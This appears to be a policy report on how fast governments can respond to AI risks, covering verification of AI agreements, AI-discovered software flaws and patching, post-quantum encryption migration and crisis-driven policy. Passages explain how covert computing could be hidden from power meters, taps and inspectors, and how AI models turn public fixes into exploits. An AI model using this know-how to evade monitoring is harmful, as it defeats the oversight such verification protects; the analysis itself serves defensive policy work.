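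*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a tap at the edge of a data centre. The tap computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves. These short fingerprints do not reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it. Inspectors receive only the hashes and later pick some at random. The company must then produce the matching data in a secure facility, where trusted computers check it against the declared work. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The device also changes the timing and some of the addressing details of each message, because a company could hide signals there. The company can monitor the inspectors' cable to check that it carries only hashes.

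Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A working system would need much more. Guards or cameras would have to rule out any other connection to the outside, and someone would have to build a secure facility whose computers can reproduce the original results, which is difficult with AI. Even then, the tap is meant only to stop the company from getting the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, and would not prevent the work itself.

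Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as heat or power use. A data centre that does secret work should use more power than its declared work can explain. However, the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the company controls.

Suppose a company declares 100 operations, each of which could plausibly use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. Inspectors cannot object to a total of 120 units. If the company uses only 80 units for the declared work, it has 40 left over. If secret operations use 0.5 units each, it can hide 80 of them, provided the chips have time to run them.

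Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 chip. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because they count capacity in the declared number format, and secret work may use a faster one. The 116 per cent is a theoretical ceiling, but a schedule designed to evade detection by the meter could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity.

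The maximum share of computing that could be hidden fell to 5.9 per cent under the tightest restrictions, with inspectors able to re-run the declared work under observed conditions. If the same share applied to a data centre with 100,000 chips, a company could still hide the work of 5,900 chips, which would count as a large amount of computing.

Factories would also have to make the taps and sensors. Close monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions in total. One device per server rack would be quicker to install but less precise.

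### Evidence from people

Whistleblower schemes need no new technology. Governments could confidentially show employees part of what their employer has declared, arrange regular meetings between employees and inspectors, and reward anyone who reports a violation. In interviews, inspectors would ask staff a narrow set of agreed questions and look for contradictions. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept messages without the permission of the country they are monitoring, but other governments may find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

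Baker and colleagues think methods that use evidence from people may be unusually practical at short notice, though nobody knows how well they would work. These methods rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. A government could restrict a secret project to a few closely watched people, which gets easier as AI does more of the engineering. Harack and colleagues would use evidence from people alongside other methods and would not make an agreement depend on it.

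### How long the equipment would take

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of verification approaches needed years of research and development. The most promising exception, in their view, was a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips to check what each was doing. In the table, the estimates for this processor and for counting chips are theirs, the estimate for evidence from staff is from Baker and colleagues, and the rest are from Harack and colleagues.

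| Method | Estimated time | What the inspected country must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared data centres | None, once inspectors have access | Visits and security cameras |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Short notice | Contact with employees |
| Taps and sensors outside the chips | Perhaps as little as several months | Foreign-approved devices in its data centres |
| Secure processor attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then installation | A device beside each chip |
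| Complete system for checking rules on data centres | A few years | Devices, hardware inspections and a shared secure data centre |
| New security features in chips | Several years to reach a meaningful share of chips | Scrutiny of its chip designs |

A complete system takes longer than a single device partly because some steps have to wait for others. Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting a design, then having the best available experts attack it, and only then manufacturing it in quantity. More engineers can shorten the first stage, but the experts need a working device to attack, and each serious flaw they find means revising the design. A government that skipped this testing might install a million devices before discovering how they can be fooled. The secure data centre can be built at the same time, so it need not delay the system.

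Most of these estimates assume a serious effort, which has hardly begun. In August 2026, 21 months after Scher and Thiergart's report, IFP judged that no AI verification technology was mature and that most promising ideas had no working prototype. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical problems. The cost of equipment is another obstacle. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP proposes a consortium and a test data centre to speed up the work.

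Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilot projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and building a system to re-run some of their work. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Involving the attackers early could save time later. Both projects are tiny compared with a data centre that holds 100,000 chips.

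The older estimates may overstate how long design and testing will take, because they predate AI models that can do many hours of engineering work unaided. Baker and colleagues expected AI to make it easier to prove mathematically that a design is free of certain flaws. But AI would also help attackers find the remaining flaws, and it would speed up manufacturing and installation less than design and testing.

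### The case for sending inspectors now

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argue that governments need not wait for any of this equipment. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could examine offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could also use AI agents to search this material for violations.

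Companies already keep most of these records. Inspectors could therefore enforce rules that a power meter cannot check, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised or a ban on training models in certain skills. The inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most computing power.

IFP, which is much more cautious about slowing AI, agrees that governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who consider the most demanding kind of audit "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Such an audit combines short-notice visits, destructive testing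 of hardware and constant checks for deception.

The inspectors Choussat and Khoja describe would stay on site, which would make monitoring more continuous but require more inspectors. The main disagreement is over whether governments would admit the inspectors and how much they would detect.

### Secrets and false records

Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. Those warheads were often under covers that hid their design, whereas inspectors in an AI company would read the design itself.

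Choussat and Khoja reply that a rival state can already steal most of what an inspector would see. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and spies can bribe them or break into the network. This is a fair point about any single secret, but theft takes time and can fail, whereas an inspector would have a complete and current view. The country with the lead would also lose more by opening its laboratories, so its consent would probably be harder to get.

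Baker and colleagues note that a third-party inspectorate could take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. Its inspectors, coming from other countries, might seem less threatening.

The records could also be false. The company runs the computers that produce the logs, and its government could order it to falsify them. Kimpson and colleagues point out that trustworthy readings from the chips would require tamper-resistant equipment that does not yet exist. Inspectors in the building would make fraud much harder, because many employees would have to keep up the same story every day, though a secret team could still work somewhere else.

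### Data centres the inspectors never see

Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could probably establish how many chips exist, but finding out where they all are is harder. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling that undermines American export controls, so a sales record does not always show where a chip is now.

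Of the 20.2 million frontier chips, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

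At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly ten months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, and 100,000 would take about a month. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could therefore break an agreement that used this threshold before a quarterly review could detect it. Better algorithms will also let smaller sites produce equally dangerous models.

Most forms of verification have this weakness, so it is a poor reason to wait for taps and sensors. Chips that need a licence to run would help, because a hidden data centre could not use them. But they are among the slowest options to introduce, and older chips would still run without a licence.

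### Recruiting inspectors and agreeing on access

Choussat and Khoja expect that inspections could begin quickly after a political shock, but they do not estimate how many inspectors would be needed or how long it would take to find them. The best precedent, the INF Treaty, is encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, banning a class of nuclear missiles. The United States set up an agency for on-site inspections in January 1988, and the first inspections began on 1 July.

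However, the agency could borrow officers and Russian speakers from the armed forces. Governments employ few people who understand how companies train frontier models, and candidates who have worked for an AI company may be politically unacceptable, as CAISI's new director was in April 2026. The INF negotiators, whose talks had started in 1981, had also settled which sites inspectors could visit and what they could examine there.

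For AI, governments would have to decide who may read source code, whether inspectors may take notes away, and what happens to military projects in the same building. Settling these questions could take much longer than recruitment. Experts can work on them before any formal talks. For example, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, examines what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie.

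### Paying for speed with secrets

Scher and Thiergart observe that more access can often make up for missing technology. A government that wants to verify detailed rules within months must open its companies to a rival. Protecting those companies' secrets means waiting for equipment that may not be ready within the warning time.

A simpler rule, such as requiring a data centre to be switched off, can avoid some of this trade-off, because inspectors can confirm that it has no power without reading any code. But switching it off also stops useful work, and IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause.

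Scher and Thiergart describe a less drastic option, in which inspectors would divide a data centre's chips into groups of, for example, 128 and restrict the flow of data between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not train a large model together efficiently. This would probably take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. But they could not tell what the AI in each group was working on, so the method would not enforce a limit on automated research.

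Governments could also begin with inspections and adopt hardware later. Choussat and Khoja expect inspections to remain effective for many years while engineers develop better tools, after which taps and secure chips could replace some of the reading of code and messages. But a country would have to open its laboratories first, in the hope that the equipment would follow, and its rival would keep whatever the inspectors had learned.

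## Software patching and encryption as measured cases

Most estimates of how long verification equipment would take to build are informed guesses, because hardly anyone has built it. Software patching and encryption offer better evidence, because engineers record when they find a flaw and when they release a fix, and standards bodies set dates for retiring old encryption methods.

### From a flaw to a protected user

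A flaw in a program stops being dangerous only after several people have acted:

1. A researcher or an AI model finds the flaw.
2. Someone checks that it is real, new and serious.
3. The finder tells the people who maintain the software.
4. The maintainers write and test a fix.
5. They release the fix in an update.
6. Users install the update.

Each step in patching a single flaw has to wait for the one before. The response time runs from discovery of the flaw to installation of the patch, and the warning time runs from discovery until attackers can exploit the flaw. AI has made discovery much faster for both defenders and attackers.

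Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). They would use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, to look for flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

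OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed that flaw, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99 per cent of the flaws still needed attention when the project launched. Anthropic had known about many of them for only a few weeks by then, so the figure does not measure the share that maintainers eventually failed to fix. Anthropic had also not yet reported how many of the flaws people had confirmed.

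By 22 May, Anthropic and the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, because finding them was no longer the slowest part of the work. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's plan to shift its support gradually towards those later steps.

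Ten thousand flaws in 45 days is about 220 a day. Suppose maintainers can fix 100 a day. After 45 days they have fixed 4,500, and 5,500 are waiting. Even if nobody finds another flaw, clearing the queue takes 55 more days. If the AI had found flaws twice as fast, it would have found 20,000, and clearing the queue would take 155 more days. A better model helps the defenders in this example only if it also checks reports, writes fixes, or helps maintainers choose which flaws to fix first.

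### The estimate of four months

The time defenders have depends on when attackers get a model as good as Mythos Preview. In August 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese and open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier. Eight months from April is December, so IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model of that quality widely by the end of 2026. That left the United States about four months to prepare.

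Half of the warning time had therefore passed when IFP published its estimate. The time left also depended on the assumed lag, which researchers measure in several ways. With a lag of six months instead of eight, the United States would have had two months left, and with a lag of four months it would have had none.

Other warnings that summer were similar but less exact. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance put the timeline at months, not years, in a June statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They called this period "the defenders' window", as quoted in Insurance Journal's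 *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

So far IFP's estimate of eight months has held up better than the shorter ones. In October, six months after Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model still scored below it on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If the lag were four months, an open-weight model would have caught up in August. But the eight months don't end until the first days of December, and the index covers only public models, which excludes any that a Chinese company or government agency has built but not released.

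Defenders will keep some of their advantage when the gap closes. IFP estimates that hacking ability doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, the best closed models improve about threefold in eight months, so defenders with access to them would still have better tools than attackers who had just caught up with Mythos Preview. Each new frontier model also starts another window of the same kind. IFP therefore expects a continuing contest, and argues that restrictions on American models, such as those the US government placed on Mythos, reduce the risk only temporarily.

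IFP's main proposal for patching, Operation Patchlight, would take three years, much longer than four months. In this national effort, AI companies and software maintainers would use frontier models to find and fix flaws in open-source code, and operators of critical infrastructure would get AI security tools and free computing power. A programme started in August 2026 would finish in 2029, but each fix protects people as soon as they install it. If the maintainers began with the software that hospitals and power companies depend on, much of the benefit could come in the first year.

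### When a fix reveals the flaw

Releasing a fix for a software flaw protects the users who install it but also reveals to everyone else that the flaw exists. In open-source projects this can happen before the release, because maintainers often add a fix to the public code and ship it to users later. Attackers have long studied fixes for this reason, but turning one into an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) used to take rare skill and a lot of time.

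In October 2026 Epoch AI found that an AI model could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Suppose an update reaches most users ten days after the fix becomes public. If a skilled attacker needs three weeks to build an exploit, most users have the update with 11 days to spare. If a model needs one day, the exploit is ready nine days before most users have the update. Maintainers can restore the margin by publishing the fix and the update together, or by getting users to install updates sooner.

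In an emergency the same month, people feared that attackers would act faster than defenders. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. Security researchers auditing it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and the PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked beforehand. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

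By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation at that point. The break-ins show that somebody had a working exploit within five days of the release, so any website that took longer to update was at risk.

It is hard to tell whether the emergency measures prevented a disaster or whether attackers were slower than people feared. Limiting access to a website works within minutes and needs no patch, so it can protect the site between a leak and an installed update. But it is expensive, and hospitals and water companies often cannot do it.

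### Mosca's inequality

Encryption takes much longer to replace than a faulty piece of software. Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without prior contact and check each other's digital signatures. A large enough quantum computer could break the common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. No such computer exists yet, but a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once one does. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose, according to its press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

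The mathematician Michele Mosca summarised the problem with three quantities: the years that data must stay secret (x), the years that migration to new encryption takes (y), and the years until someone can break the old encryption (z). If

x + y > z

it is already too late to protect some of the data.

Suppose a hospital must keep its patients' records secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to replace its encryption, and expects attackers to be able to break the old encryption in 12 years. The first two periods add up to 15 years, three more than the 12 it expects to have. A record sent one year from now must stay secret until year 11, and it will. A record sent in year 4 must stay secret until year 14, but anyone who copied it can read it in year 12. The hospital will fail to protect any record it sends between year 2 and year 5, when the new encryption is ready.

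The old encryption stops being good enough for new records in year 2, so the warning time is z − x, or two years. The response time is y, or five years. The margin is therefore minus three years, which means the hospital is already late even though the break is 12 years away.

Digital signatures usually give more time. A signature that proves who is at the other end of a connection has to resist forgery only during that connection, so x is close to zero and the organisation has nearly all of z to replace it. Engineers have therefore tended to replace key agreement before signatures.

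### Deadlines and progress

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptography standards, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. The most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Cryptographers call these methods post-quantum because they run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones.

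An executive order in June 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The details are in a NIST report published in October, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) and Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, describe its timetable. Before the events of December 2026, the main dates were:

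| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use post-quantum methods |
| 2029 | Google's target for finishing its own migration |
| 2030 | US federal agencies must have replaced their methods for agreeing on keys |
| 2031 | US federal agencies must have replaced their digital signatures |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods, so organisations that still use them accept a known risk |
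| After 2035 | NIST no longer allows them under its standards |

Agencies must start with their most sensitive systems, as Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports.

Progress on post-quantum encryption is uneven. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that most of the human traffic it handled already used post-quantum key agreement. A few companies make most browsers and run much of the web's infrastructure, so they could upgrade both ends of a connection without asking anyone else. Post-quantum signatures are further behind, and so are factories, utilities and government offices with old equipment, some of which no one can update. These organizations often have to find out where they use encryption before they can replace it.

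### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Two discoveries became public within a week, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It found that the two standards were theoretically somewhat weaker than cryptographers had thought. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that an attack would almost certainly need a quantum computer and an almost unimaginable amount of computing power.

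The other discovery affects encryption that people use now. On 2 December the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies disclosed that AI companies had told them of findings that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration. Eight large technology companies endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

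On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a second joint statement, this time with OpenAI alone. Over the previous few months, each company had been testing models that it had not yet released, and each had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies gave three assurances about the limits of the problem:

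- The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.
- They have nothing to do with Anthropic's research on lattices.
- They are not an immediate threat to the public.

The companies did not name the affected methods or publish their own methods, and they have restricted access to the findings. They also moved up their schedule for migrating their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

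British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and saw no immediate threat. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. Only weeks after publishing its last timetable for retiring the old methods, it is preparing an earlier one.

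Nobody with access to the findings has said publicly how serious they are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that the findings might break a method completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind it. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected, based on which methods the NSA listed for replacement. Google then announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would reject keys that use one such curve, P-256, if they belong to certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities. This fits Valsorda's inference, but Google gave no reason. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

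### What a discovery does to the inequality

People who used Mosca's inequality usually estimated z from progress in building quantum computers, which engineers can follow year by year. A mathematical discovery can suddenly reduce z without a new machine, while the time that data must stay secret and the time needed to replace old equipment stay the same.

In the hospital example, suppose a discovery cuts z from 12 years to 6. The sum of x and y is still 15 years, so it now exceeds z by nine years instead of three. The hospital will fail to protect data sent between four years ago and five years from now. Migration cannot protect the data from the past four years, because spies already have copies. Migrating in two years instead of five would reduce the unprotected period from nine years to six.

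If z falls below y, there is a second problem. If z is three years and y, the migration time, is five, attackers could spend two years reading the hospital's messages as it sent them, and could also forge its signatures. Signatures then become as urgent as secrecy. Valsorda still puts secrecy first, but thinks replacing signatures can no longer wait.

How far z has fallen depends on when someone else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies found them separately within months, which suggests that a third with a comparable model could too. If outsiders are eight months behind in mathematics, as IFP estimates they are in general, they could have such a model by the second half of 2027. That date is a rough guess, because the models that found the weaknesses are unreleased and may be further ahead than usual. It would leave Anthropic and OpenAI just enough time for their own migration, but it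 is more than two years before the first federal deadline.

Organisations can shorten y, but a hurried migration costs more and can take important systems down. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) compares the rush to the effort to prepare computers for the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing that made that effort work. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks that people have read too much into the warnings and that migration is a strategic priority, not an emergency. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had a briefing on the findings, calls the matter urgent. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to move quickly.

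A business can follow both views by treating its systems differently. Changing key agreement on a modern web server is a small, well-tested job that protects every later message, so there is little reason to wait. A mistake in replacing the signatures on a power company's thousands of remote devices can do serious damage, so the company should test the change first.

### Why ten years of earlier work matters

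Organisations can respond only because NIST started in 2016, when a dangerous quantum computer might still have been decades away. NIST took nearly eight years to publish its first standards, and federal agencies will have had about seven more to adopt them. On the same schedule, an effort that began in December 2026 would produce its first standards in 2034 and finish around 2041.

A crisis might speed up that schedule, but the selection was slow because the candidates needed testing. NIST invited cryptographers to attack them, and Dustin Moody, who leads the work, told Johnson that every round had eliminated at least one because of newly found flaws. Governments choosing a replacement in a hurry could easily have picked SIKE, a candidate that survived several years of study before two Belgian researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

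AI is now helping to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview helped the company's researchers find a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature method. No working product depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is still choosing new methods and can reject the weak ones. That argument holds only if AI does not undermine all the candidates.

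Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also explains why some discoveries take longer to interpret than others. If an attack recovers a secret key in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see that it works. If it only makes codebreaking somewhat faster, experts may have to check the reasoning, and even a computer-checked proof helps only if someone has stated the theorem correctly. The partial weaknesses that would give the most warning can therefore take the longest to diagnose.

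NIST has also prepared for the possibility that its main choices fail. One of its 2024 signature standards does not use lattices, and in March 2025 it chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. An organisation benefits from these alternatives only if it can switch quickly. To do so, it needs to know where each system uses encryption and be able to replace the method without rebuilding the system, which engineers call crypto-agility. If the hospital used its five-year migration to shorten the next one to one year, a later discovery would leave it with four fewer years of unprotected records.

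## Whether a crisis makes governments act fast enough

Treaties, inspections and new encryption take years partly because governments have other priorities. Many people expect a serious AI incident to change that. Their argument has three premises:

1. A shock creates the political will to act.
2. Political will shortens the response.
3. The shortened response is working before the worst harm arrives.

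Baker and colleagues think the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 suggest that a severe enough threat can lead to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

The most detailed version of this argument as applied to AI comes from Chatham House, a British policy institute. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules are nearly impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first and international institutions are weak. A crisis could make doing nothing worse for governments than cooperating. They call preparing for that moment "second-best" because an agreement reached beforehand would be better.

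### From shock to political will

Political scientists call a shock of this kind a focusing event. Thomas Birkland defines it as a sudden, rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. In John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, change becomes likely when people recognise a problem, someone already has a workable solution, and politicians have a reason to adopt it, so attention alone is not enough. The window closes when any of these conditions no longer holds.

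AI incidents may not fit Birkland's definition well. Ten days after the break-in at Hugging Face, the public learned who was responsible. In December 2026, American officials knew about the new weaknesses in encryption before the public did. Nobody has yet named the affected methods, which makes it hard to campaign about the danger.

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises, including the financial crisis and COVID-19. In 2007–08, all the major economies had failing banks at the same time, experts understood how the failures spread, and central banks and finance ministries had the authority to step in. Governments cooperated closely. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, but countries blamed one another, people treated expertise as partisan, the WHO could not enforce its advice, and each government largely improvised.

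The third case is WannaCry, a malicious program that in May 2017 locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for dealing with the problem.

The amount of harm did not determine the amount of reform. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers alike, and it happens in a field with trusted experts and established ways to cooperate. An AI crisis could easily fail to meet these conditions. If an American model damaged only American hospitals, Chinese officials might see no reason to accept limits of their own. A crisis might also frighten a government into developing AI faster to defend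 itself.

### What past crises produced

Times in the table run from the crisis itself, except for COVID-19, where they run from the WHO's declaration of an emergency. A decision means that a law was signed, a treaty text was agreed or an organisation was founded.

| Crisis | Response | Time to decision | Time to full operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | US bank rescue fund | 18 days | 6 weeks (first payments) |
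| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Federal screeners at US airports | 2 months | 14 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | 5 months | 6 months (in force) |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, a safety body run by the nuclear industry | 8 months | 6 years 9 months (target for training programmes) |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Partial ban on nuclear tests | 9 months | 12 months (in force) |
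| Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | Basel III rules on bank capital | 2 years 3 months | More than 10 years |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | REAL ID standard for identity cards | 3 years 8 months | 23 years 8 months |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months | Not in force by the end of 2025 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years 2 months | 13 years (first review meeting) |

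Five of the nine decisions came within a year, but only four of the responses were operating within 14 months. Those four used money, existing institutions, or staff who could learn the job in weeks.

### The steps that get shorter

A crisis can put a subject at the top of the agenda, change votes and release money within days. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. The House of Representatives rejected a bill to create a rescue fund on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply that day. A revised bill became law four days later.

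A crisis can speed up diplomacy too. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's board ordered the drafting of two conventions, one requiring countries to report accidents that could affect others and one arranging emergency help. Experts from 62 countries met to draft them from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September. The notification convention took effect on 27 October and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

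The experts could draft so quickly because much of the thinking was already done. Watanabe explains in *Multilateral conventions* that the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency help in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The notification convention also needed only three countries to bring it into force, and it required them to do little more than provide information promptly.

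GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the two conventions do not cover reactor operation or accident prevention. A Hungarian delegate at the session that adopted them called them "merely the first step along the road", according to the IAEA's record. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does cover the safe operation of reactors, took eight years to agree. Its parties review one another's reports but have no right to inspect one another's reactors.

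This pattern fits the main finding by Wilkinson and colleagues that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones. After 2008, the existing G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and the new Financial Stability Board replaced an earlier forum. Chatham House goes further in its summary of the study, warning that attempts to build such institutions from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail. INPO is a partial exception because it had no direct predecessor, although companies that already ran the plants founded it.

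### The steps that stay slow

How quickly a government can hire and train staff depends on the job. In November 2001 Congress gave the government a year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport, and the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) met the deadline by hiring tens of thousands of people. New screeners needed 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of training at work, but few people could learn to inspect a frontier AI company in 100 hours.

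Construction was harder to speed up. Under the same law, airports had until the end of 2002 to screen all checked bags for explosives. Some had to rebuild their terminals to fit the machines, and Congress gave them up to another year.

Professional standards took longer still. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities formally set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, according to the industry account *our history*. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* describes the response as swift and decisive, which fits the founding but not the later work on training. In December 1984 the industry was still promising to have ten main training programmes at each existing plant ready for accreditation by the end of 1985, according to a document from the American nuclear regulator, the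 NRC. In January 1985 a senator introduced a bill to create a national training academy, which also gave the industry a reason to act before Congress did.

Regulators took time to write new standards for banks, then gave banks time to meet them. They published Basel III, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, in December 2010 and phased it in until January 2019. Some of this delay was deliberate, because banks that had to raise capital quickly might have cut lending while economies were weak.

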